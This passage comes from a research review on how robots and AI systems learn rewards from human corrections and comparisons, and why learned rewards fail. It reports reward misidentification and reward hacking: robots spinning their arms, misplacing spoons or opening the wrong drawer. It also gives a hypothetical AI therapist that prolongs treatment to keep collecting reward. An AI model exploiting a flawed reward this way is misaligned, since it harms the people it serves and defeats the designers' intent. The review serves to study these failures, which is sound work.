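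They then ran two studies with a real seven-joint arm. In the first, ten people corrected a robot that learned from pushes and one that did not. Participants used significantly less force and time to correct the learning robot, and on average rated how well it understood them at 5.10 out of 7, compared with 1.70 for the other.

The second study compared the two updates. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot carrying a cup to a table. In one task, the robot's only error was carrying the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the path they should teach and told them which update the robot was using.

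| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in the cup's angle | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in the cup's height | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
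| Time and force spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants also felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-at-a-time robot. The restriction reduced unintended learning, but in the simpler task it made the robot worse at learning the one thing people were trying to teach. The robot considered only three features, all easy to understand, so the study provides little evidence about a system with hundreds.

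The rule also assumes that the largest change is the intended one, so it filters out small accepted costs but can fail completely on large ones. If moving the arm away from the laptop had lengthened the path by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the robot would have updated only the weight on path length, and in the wrong direction.

### Pushes that make sense only together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make something worse temporarily. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so her first push moves that arm the right way but squeezes or stretches the bag. Her second push brings the other arm along and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation infers that she doesn't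 care about the bag.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes instead. For each candidate reward, they add up the value of the path after every push, counting later paths more heavily, and subtract the effort of pushing. They then compare this score with the best possible score under that reward for the same number of pushes. If the person cares about the bag, even her best sequence squeezes it briefly, so a brief squeeze is only weak evidence that she doesn't care about it.

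Nine people each corrected the arms five times, and the robot had to identify their assigned reward from three candidates.

| How the robot used the pushes | Correct reward identified |
|---|---|
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| The whole sequence | 82% |

Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the robot that treated each push separately learned nothing useful about which reward people had. The squeeze is an accepted cost in the full sense, and the method handles it by accounting for the fact that no single push could have avoided it. The task was otherwise favourable, since the true reward was always one of the three candidates.

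### Corrections that no known feature explains

All these methods assume that the robot has a feature for what the person is trying to correct. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers what happens when it doesn't. A person pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. The assistant that sees layovers but not fares makes the same mistake.

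Their solution is to ask whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot noticed. Suppose, in a simplified case, that she pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 3 downwards, a total force of 5. If she had only wanted the arm lower, a force of 3 straight down would have been enough. The wasted effort, measured in squares, is 25 − 9 = 16. Bobu and colleagues estimate the robot's confidence in its explanation as

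confidence = constant / (squared effort of the actual push − squared effort of the most efficient push)

If she had pushed with a force of only 1 sideways and 3 downwards, the wasted effort would have been 1 and the robot's confidence 16 times as high. The robot converts its confidence into a probability that a known feature explains the push and multiplies the usual update by that probability, so it learns almost nothing from a push that no known feature explains.

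To calibrate the method, they recorded single corrections from 12 people and found that the robot's confidence was significantly higher when it had the relevant feature than when it didn't. Another 12 people corrected a robot in four tasks. In two of them, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct, and the new method brought its movements significantly closer to the intended ones than the ordinary update did. In the other two, there was no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

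The method limits the damage but does not discover the missing feature. It can also fail when a known feature happens to explain the behaviour well. In the 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate a path that kept the cup away from their bodies, again without including that distance among the robot's features. Some paths also stayed well clear of a laptop, and from a path like this the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a direct route past the laptop, and from a path like theirs the robot correctly judged that its known features did not explain the demonstration.

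This failure matters more for accepted costs than the successes do. A liking for layovers fits the traveller's bookings on her usual route, so an assistant that could not see fares would have no reason to doubt it, however carefully it measured its confidence. It would need bookings in which low fares and layovers did not occur together, comparable to the direct routes past the laptop.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

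A person can create that separation herself by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the robot replay the same motion while the person moves objects around until she finds the motion acceptable. The path's length and the arm's posture stay the same, so they cannot explain the improvement. If she moves only the laptop, the improvement must come from the laptop's new position.

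Their system, FERRET, learns from *traces*, short sequences that run from a bad situation to a good one. A trace can show the arm moving away from the laptop or the laptop moving away from the arm. FERRET fits a score for how bad each situation is, and this score should fall steadily along the trace. One version, the relational model, describes every object by its type, its attributes and its position relative to the robot's hand, so it can learn from both kinds of trace. Two other versions infer the relations between objects from the scene's geometry. Ngui and colleagues compared all three with an earlier method that also learns from traces but receives less information about the scene.

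When nothing stood beside the laptop, all the models could learn to avoid it from movements of the arm. The researchers then put a cup next to the laptop but kept the rule that only the laptop mattered. Moving the arm away from one object now also moved it away from the other, and every model trained on these robot corrections learned to avoid the area around both. When trained on traces in which the laptop moved instead of the arm, the relational model learned something close to the true rule. The two geometric versions marked too wide an area as bad, and the earlier method failed to connect the rule with the laptop.

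The result shows that scene edits can contain information that corrections to the robot lack, and that a model needs a suitable description of the scene to use that information. Ngui and colleagues made the edits themselves and have not yet run a user study, so the result does not show that ordinary people would provide such clean edits. Someone tidying a real table might well move the cup along with the laptop.

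Scene edits also don't show how much the person minds the detour. A robot can learn from them that she wants the arm away from her laptop, but not whether she thinks another ten centimetres of clearance is worth a path twice as long. Ngui and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, asking people to stop editing as soon as the motion becomes acceptable. This could reveal how people trade clearance against path length.

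## What goes wrong when rewards are learned from comparisons?

Someone who compares two recordings of a robot says only which one she prefers, without the direction and force that a push on the robot's arm would give. The learner has to work out which of the many differences between the recordings mattered to her. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023) was the first systematic study of how this inference goes wrong. In three simulated tasks, the learned rewards predicted new comparisons with more than 92% accuracy, yet robots trained on them did far worse than robots trained on the true rewards.

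### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In the reaching task, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot has to bring a spoon carrying pieces of food to a patient's mouth, and in the scratching task it has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known formula for the true reward. For reaching, the reward at each moment is

true reward = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (torque₁² + torque₂²)

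A torque is the turning force that a motor applies at a joint, so the second term charges the arm for effort.

The researchers trained an expert robot on the true reward and recorded it while it acted at random for some fraction of the time, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. The largest dataset had 324 recordings. Comparing each with every other gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. The researchers used the true reward, not human judgments, to pick the winner of each pair. A neural network learned a reward from these results using the Bradley-Terry formula. A new robot then spent a million steps learning by trial and error to maximise the network's score.

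Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward makes few errors on comparisons outside its training data, but a robot that optimises it scores poorly on the true reward. They measured the errors on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate recordings. The results below use the largest dataset, with success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
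|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

A robot can also fail because its training did not find the behaviour that the learned reward scores highest. To rule this out, the researchers scored both robots with both rewards. In the reaching task, the robot trained on the learned reward got 45.0 by that reward, and the competent robot got 3.4. By the true reward, the robot trained on the learned reward got −42.7, and the competent robot got −5.6. The ranking also reversed in the other two tasks, so the training had worked and the learned reward was at fault.

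More comparisons helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.603 with 52,326. In the reaching task, success rose only from 0.040 to 0.100, and the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### A reward for effort

Effort is an accepted cost in the reaching task. Using less torque always raises the true reward if nothing else changes, but the arm needs some torque to reach the target. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward penalised torque at the first joint but rewarded it at the second at almost every moment. They say torque at the second joint should mostly have been penalised, as it was in a reward they trained without irrelevant inputs.

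This is the study's closest result to a wrong-signed weight on an accepted cost, but it is less clear than it first appears. The researchers measured how the learned reward changes when the torque input increases slightly. Torque can be positive or negative, depending on which way the motor turns the joint, and effort is its square. A slight increase from +0.5 therefore means more effort, while the same increase from −0.5 brings the torque closer to zero and means less. Because the true reward penalizes effort, it also rises with torque when the torque is negative. A learned reward that rises with torque in both directions is wrong, but it rewards extra effort only when the torque is positive.

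Michaud, Gleave and Russell inspected learned rewards this way earlier, in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), and warned that the method can miss problems. A more direct check would be a version of the removal test, using the learned reward to score two recordings that differ only in effort. Tien and colleagues do not report such a test.

The scratching task offers a second hint. Its true reward also penalises effort, but the learned reward gave positive weights to the robot's actions at two joints. The robot then turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to stay near the itch. The wrong weights visibly affected its behaviour, although the same doubt about direction applies.

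A hidden benefit, like the fares missing from the booking assistant's records, cannot explain the result in the reaching task, because the network's input included the distance from the fingertip to the target. The researchers do not explain why the weight on the second torque was positive.

### Spinning arms and misplaced spoons

The most obvious failure in the reaching task, in which the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast, had a different cause. Rotation speed is not part of the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight.

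A small weight in a learned reward can have a large effect once a robot optimises that reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of distance from the target subtracts 1 from the score and each unit of speed adds 0.01. If speeds in the recordings never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.05 and rarely decides a comparison. But a robot that spins at a speed of 500 gains 5, which can outweigh its distance from the target. The real network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded arm that was spinning above both.

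In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant, but the network used it wrongly. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where moving it towards the back of the head always brought it closer to the mouth, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction. In a simplified version, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 under both rewards, and a spoon at the mouth scores 0. A spoon 20 cm behind the mouth should score −20, but the learned reward gives it +20.

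These errors need different remedies. A designer can stop the spinning by removing speed from the network's inputs, with no loss because nobody cares about speed. If she removed torque, the robot would no longer be rewarded for effort, but the reward would also no longer encourage it to save effort. A feeding robot cannot learn to feed anyone if its reward ignores the spoon's position.

### What makes the errors more likely

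Tien and colleagues call features that have no effect on the true reward *distractors*. In the reaching task, these included the joint angles and rotation speeds. Performance improved greatly when they removed all the distractors, and fell almost linearly as they put more back. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the main error involved a relevant feature.

Distractors can do harm even when they are unrelated to the task. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added many purely random features to simulated robot tasks. Their method, which repeatedly cuts the weakest connections from the inputs and tries new ones, significantly outperformed several standard methods of learning from comparisons.

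Mistakes by the judge also made rewards worse. Tien and colleagues tried four imperfect judges:

- One chose with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry formula, as the traveller does.
- One gave less weight to the earlier parts of a recording.
- One skipped any pair in which both recordings were bad.
- One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The first judge mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Rewards learned from this judge and from the one that skipped bad pairs were at least as accurate on the test as those learned from a perfect judge, but robots trained on them performed much worse. The judge that skipped bad pairs labelled the rest correctly, so the harm probably comes from the missing evidence about bad behaviour.

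Missing information had the largest effect. In one version of the feeding task, the network's input left out what happened to the food. Robots trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. They succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the input included everything relevant. The second figure is higher than the 60.3% in the main results, apparently because this experiment used a larger network.

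A robot trained on the true reward without seeing the food succeeded 99.0% of the time. It could learn to keep the spoon steady because its reward still depended on whether the food arrived. Information about the food was therefore needed to judge feeding but not to do it. A booking assistant that cannot see fares is in a similar position.

Larger networks did not reliably help. They steadily improved performance on the feeding task with the largest dataset, but on the reaching task, performance rose and then fell as networks grew. With small datasets, larger networks did worse.

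Training still failed on the scratching task even with more data, a larger network, no distractors, perfect answers and full information. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. Performance improved drastically when the researchers gave the network a ready-made signal for whether a scratch had occurred. The network's earlier inputs already contained all the necessary information, but it had not learned how to combine them.

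### Why the test gives no warning

The researchers made new recordings for the 1,770 test pairs, but they made them in the same way as the training recordings. Very few showed a spoon behind someone's head, so a reward that was wrong about such cases could still pass the test. Likewise, testing a booking assistant on more bookings from the traveller's usual route would not reveal that it favours layovers.

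A robot that maximises a learned reward looks for whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it is unlike the behaviour in the recordings, and this may be where the reward is most mistaken. Tien and colleagues showed the difference with EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards. The distance depends on the situations in which the rewards are compared, and zero means that they are equivalent. They applied EPIC to rewards for the feeding task, learned from a perfect judge and from the judge who used the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

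| Distance from the true reward | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| In the recorded situations | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| In situations the robots reached during training | 0.130 | 0.164 |

A designer who had only the recordings would have picked the worse reward. In another experiment, a reward with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

Tien and colleagues tried to keep the robot close to the recorded behaviour, but this made performance worse. They trained a second network to detect departures from that behaviour, subtracted a penalty for them from the reward, and tried four penalty strengths. Performance apparently got worse because the robot learned to exploit errors in the second network too.

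Tien and colleagues also tried asking for new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded the current robot ten times, added comparisons involving the new recordings and updated the reward. Test error stayed very low, but performance stayed poor. This appears to conflict with Christiano and colleagues' finding that continuing to ask for comparisons stopped their system from exploiting its learned reward. However, the result is weak evidence against asking for more comparisons, because Tien and colleagues describe their attempt as preliminary and started from a reward that was already wrong.

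Research on language models gives further reason to distrust accuracy as a guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward's accuracy and the performance of a model trained on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy can mislead when the trained model's outputs differ from those in the accuracy test.

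### How far simulated judges can be trusted

Tien and colleagues chose tasks that showed the failure, so their results do not indicate how common it is. In a fourth task, landing a spacecraft, the learned reward also had high test accuracy and led to very poor landings. But with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the two larger datasets produced rewards that were roughly right. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. Each result also comes from only three training runs, although the gaps in reaching and scratching are too large to plausibly be due to chance variation in training.

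The simulated judges are a more serious limitation. Their choices are based on the true reward of every recording, with errors that follow simple rules. People, however, can disagree with the reward formula itself. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most human judges preferred the recording with the lower true reward, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

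People's mistakes may also depend on the feature that is a cost. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that large torques can make a robot look unstable and so make recordings harder to judge. They simulated several kinds of error tied to what the recordings showed. In some cases, a leading method for filtering out wrong answers did much worse with these errors than with random ones, and methods without a filter often beat it. In one walking task, however, errors tied to torque were easier to filter than random ones. Still, if a judge makes more errors as effort increases, those errors could bias the weight on effort in a way that random mistakes would not.

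### The same failure in later studies

Other researchers have since found similar failures, mostly with irrelevant features or mistaken goals rather than with costs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues returned to HalfCheetah. They trained a robot and a reward together, then froze the reward and used it to train new robots from scratch. When the first robot had more practice between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but the robots trained later ran worse. They suspect that the recordings then included too little bad running for the reward to guide an untrained robot.

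In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) found the failure in small grid worlds. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found it in simulated robot arms in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, which proposes learning from people's stated reasons. In their picking task, the judge always preferred the robot to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. A standard learned reward correctly predicted 98.0% of new comparisons with the same colours. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 54.0%, close to guessing.

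With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, so the reward usually favoured the smaller cube because it was red. The experiment again used synthetic judgements and three training runs. The swapped test reveals a problem that an ordinary test misses, but a designer would have to suspect colour before thinking to make one.

Some recent reward models are meant to work for many robots and tasks. They use video of a robot and a written instruction to score how well the robot is doing. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model of this kind, RoboReward, often gave full marks to a robot that was handling the wrong object. The paper's own model, also called Robometer, learned partly from comparisons between recordings.

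Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that Robometer has a similar weakness. They used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

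Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Most attempts achieved little and scored low. Training made these attempts less common and made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common.

Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. This error was hard to see in the overall accuracy because wrong-drawer failures made up about a sixth of all failures, and the rest were easier to score correctly. Unlike the spinning arm's behaviour in Tien and colleagues' study, which was largely absent from the test recordings, the wrong drawers were there from the start, so a designer could have found the problem by scoring those failures separately. Luo and colleagues used such scores to predict, before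 training, which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

Human judgements of real robots suggest that ordinary accuracy can sometimes be enough to reveal a bad reward. In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with people's ratings of recorded robots. Guessing would match people's judgements on 50% of comparisons. The models matched them on 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the robot high scores because it was making progress with the lid.

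## What if the cost is a step towards the goal?

Unlike the traveller's layover, some accepted costs help to bring about what a person wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) begin *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only to stay healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

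In the second case the vegetables are an accepted cost, like the cargo the captain throws overboard, because Alice would happily skip them if she could be just as healthy without them. But their benefit is harder to record than a cheap fare because it comes long after the meal. Even a complete record of what Alice ate and what else was on the table would leave it out.

### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the *reward* of a situation is how good it is at that moment. Its *value* is that reward plus all the reward it is likely to lead to. Suppose a plate of vegetables is worth −1 to Alice as she eats it and 3 in later health, while ice cream is worth 1 as she eats it and −2 later. The vegetables then have a value of 2 and the ice cream a value of −1. If Alice chooses by value, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will pick the vegetables 95% of the time. An assistant that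 treats her choices as a guide to what she enjoys would conclude that she enjoys vegetables more than ice cream by 3, when she actually enjoys them less by 2.

The same confusion can arise when people compare short clips of behaviour. The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised, assumes that a person's choice depends only on the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this is implausible. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the first has the higher partial return even though its car is about to crash.

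Most people would surely prefer the car that escapes. A learner that assumes partial return has to explain this preference using only what happens inside the clips, and one possible explanation is that people like scraping walls.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When people recruited online compared clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid, regret predicted their choices better than partial return did. The regret model has its own weakness, since it assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

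### A trap with three states

Marklund and colleagues use a small example, in which an agent moves between three states, to show how much damage the confusion can do. One state is an *instrumental goal*, which the person wants only as a means, and another is a *terminal goal*, which she wants for its own sake.

| State | Reward per step | What happens if the agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise remains |
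| Instrumental goal | −1 | It reaches the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | It returns to the common state |

The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal, but it always leaves the terminal goal after one step. M is large and ε is small, so the agent has to take a penalty of 1 to reach something much better, and then usually waits a long time for another chance.

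Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and then starts again. It earns 99 every 102 steps:

average reward = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.99 / 1.02 ≈ 0.97 per step

No policy does better. Now suppose the agent maximises a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that matches the true reward except that it gives the instrumental goal M/20, or 5, instead of −1.

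| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever, which earns the lowest possible true reward. The proxy reward for the terminal goal is still 20 times that for the instrumental goal, but to collect it the agent would have to return to the common state for about 100 steps.

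The agent stays at the instrumental goal only when the proxy reward there exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. With a proxy reward of 0.5, it would keep moving and behave perfectly. A "small" proxy reward is therefore small only compared with M. The threshold is always above zero, so if the proxy is right about the other two states, the agent gets stuck only when the proxy gives the disliked state a positive reward instead of a negative one.

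### How much confusion it takes

Marklund and colleagues use the word *conflation* for a proxy that mixes reward with value. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the proxy and V* the value of each state under the best policy. The proxy conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The definition allows for c and k because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to it everywhere, does not change which policy has the best average. It also requires that V* is not itself just a rescaled and shifted copy of r.

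The agent in the example never stops, so its total future reward could be infinite. V* therefore adds up how far each future reward is above or below the best long-run average, which is 0.97 here. The table gives each state's value relative to the common state's.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixture of 97% reward and 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
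| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The instrumental goal is unpleasant, but it is one step away from a reward of 100, so its value is almost as high as the terminal goal's. Mixing just over 2% of the value into the reward is enough to trap the agent at the instrumental goal. At 3%, staying there earns 1.94 a step by the mixed reward, while always moving earns about 1.

Theorem 1, the general result for this three-state example, assumes that the degree of conflation never falls below some fixed β* > 0, whatever M and ε are. Under that assumption, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues prove this in an extended version of the paper for M > 9/β*² and ε < β*/3. These bounds are cautious. To satisfy them with 3% conflation, M must exceed 10,000, although 100 was enough in the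 table.

Theorem 2 concerns where conflation comes from, and applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. It makes four assumptions:

- The person scores a clip by the rewards so far plus the value of the state in which it ends, and chooses between clips with logistic probabilities, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The learner assumes that she added up only rewards.
- Each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain.
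- The learner has unlimited data and can assign any reward to any state.

Under these assumptions, the learned reward r̂ differs from the value V* only by a constant. Both clips start in the same state, so the reward there cancels out and the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. The learner treats those values as rewards. For example, someone comparing staying at the instrumental goal with going on to the terminal goal will prefer going on 88% of the time, because the terminal goal's value is 1.97 higher. The learner therefore assigns the terminal goal a reward 1.97 higher than the instrumental goal's, when the true difference is 101.

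Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state example. For every ε between 0 and 1, and every M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), an agent that maximises the learned reward gets an average true reward of −1. When ε is 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. The trip to the terminal goal is worth making whenever M is above 1, so the agent gets stuck in almost all of those cases.

With longer clips, the learned reward blends reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say the severe failure persists, but Theorem 3 covers only single steps.

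The learned reward in Theorem 3 still ranks the states sensibly. An agent at the instrumental goal that looked only one step ahead would move on, since moving on scores 99.03 and staying scores 97.06. An agent that adds up the learned reward over time gets stuck there because it counts the same future benefit again at every step.

### Where agents could get stuck

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

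- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, although their reward is well below average.

Changing ε shows why the first property matters. If ε were 1, the agent could reach the terminal goal every third step and would earn an average of 33 per step. Even a learned reward equal to value would then do no harm, because under that reward the agent would average 33.3 per step by always moving and 33 by staying at the instrumental goal. Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem about vulnerable environments to later work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

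In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on rewards learned from expert play and from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. They then froze the learned reward from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the new agent earned more of the learned reward while its game score collapsed.

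In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a video from the study that shows the agent climbing to the top rung and staying there. The learned reward is high while it climbs. The top rung fits both properties, since the agent can stand there indefinitely but can finish the level only once.

The video is good evidence that an agent can get stuck on a step towards a goal, but weaker evidence that people's foresight caused it. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward from the best of several runs, and they had several runs only with a simulated judge, which compared clips by the game's own points. That judge would not have preferred a clip because the agent was getting closer to the key. They suggest that agents exploited learned rewards that were badly timed over short stretches. In some runs they also automatically labelled the expert's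 clips as better than the agent's, which could have given credit to anything the expert did on the way to the key. Standing on a ladder also loses the player no points, so it is a step towards the key but not much of a cost.

The study's human judges are a better example of people rewarding a means. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, although Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Under the resulting reward, the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In other games, the judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

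Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward only when it was frozen. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' finding that fresh comparisons prevent such exploitation.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist the urge to wash his hands for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. The patient puts up with the exercise to get well. Suppose a company learned a reward from comparisons between transcripts of such sessions, and the reward gave credit for each short success. The AI therapist could then get the most reward by repeating one-minute exercises indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. The company would probably notice and correct this, but it might then have to do the same for another step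 in the treatment.

### Paying for progress

Designers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent learns slowly if it earns nothing until it reaches the goal. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can fail in a similar way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to its destination. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again without arriving.

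Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lacked a particular form. The safe form is the same potential-based change that inverse reinforcement learning cannot detect. The designer pays the agent for changes in the potential Φ:

extra reward for going from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward never changes which policies are best, and that any other addition can change them unless the designer knows more about the environment.

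If we use the values in the three-state example as potentials and ignore discounting, the agent gets an extra 97.06 for arriving at the instrumental goal, nothing extra for staying there, and an extra 1.97 for going on to the terminal goal, then loses 99.03 for returning to the common state. These extra rewards add up to zero over each round, and the agent still loses 1 for each step it stays at the instrumental goal. In the bicycle example, the agent would lose as much by riding away as it had gained by riding closer.

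Potential-based shaping therefore shows that rewarding a means can be harmless. But it assumes that the designer is adding to a true reward already in place. A learner that has mistaken value for reward has no separate true reward to add to, and it rewards the agent for every step spent at the instrumental goal instead of for arriving there.

### When people judge decisions

Learning from comparisons may also be safer than Theorem 2 suggests, depending on how people make them. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study what happens if people judge by regret while the learner assumes partial return. The learner then learns *advantages* instead of rewards. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action in the same situation, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have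 negative advantages.

In the three-state example, moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0 and staying there has an advantage of −1.97. An agent that uses these numbers as rewards moves on. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards never changes which policies are best. The same person with the same goals could therefore produce a trapped agent if she judges clips by where they end, or a good one if she judges the decisions in them.

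The guarantee weakens when the advantages are only estimates. Adding the same amount to every advantage does not change the predicted choices between clips of equal length, so comparing these clips cannot show where zero is. If the estimates give some loop of behaviour a positive total, the agent will repeat it forever and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should continue.

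Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated judges. They compared agents that added up the estimated advantages as if they were rewards with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of them. When the comparisons included zero-reward steps after the end of the task, the best actions' estimates moved closer to zero, but this did not fully solve the problem.

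They also give this as a reason the standard method has worked so well for chatbots. Developers have usually treated each reply as a complete task, so the model picks a good reply without adding up learned scores over the conversation. Adding up those scores traps the agent in the three-state example.

For accepted costs, the larger limitation is that an advantage depends on what each action leads to. Eating vegetables may have the highest advantage for Alice when the alternative is ordinary ice cream. An assistant can't tell from this that she would switch to a healthy ice cream if she could get one. It will behave well with the foods Alice had to choose from, but it has not learned whether she likes vegetables.

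### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that the learner estimate reward and value separately. They assume that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final state)

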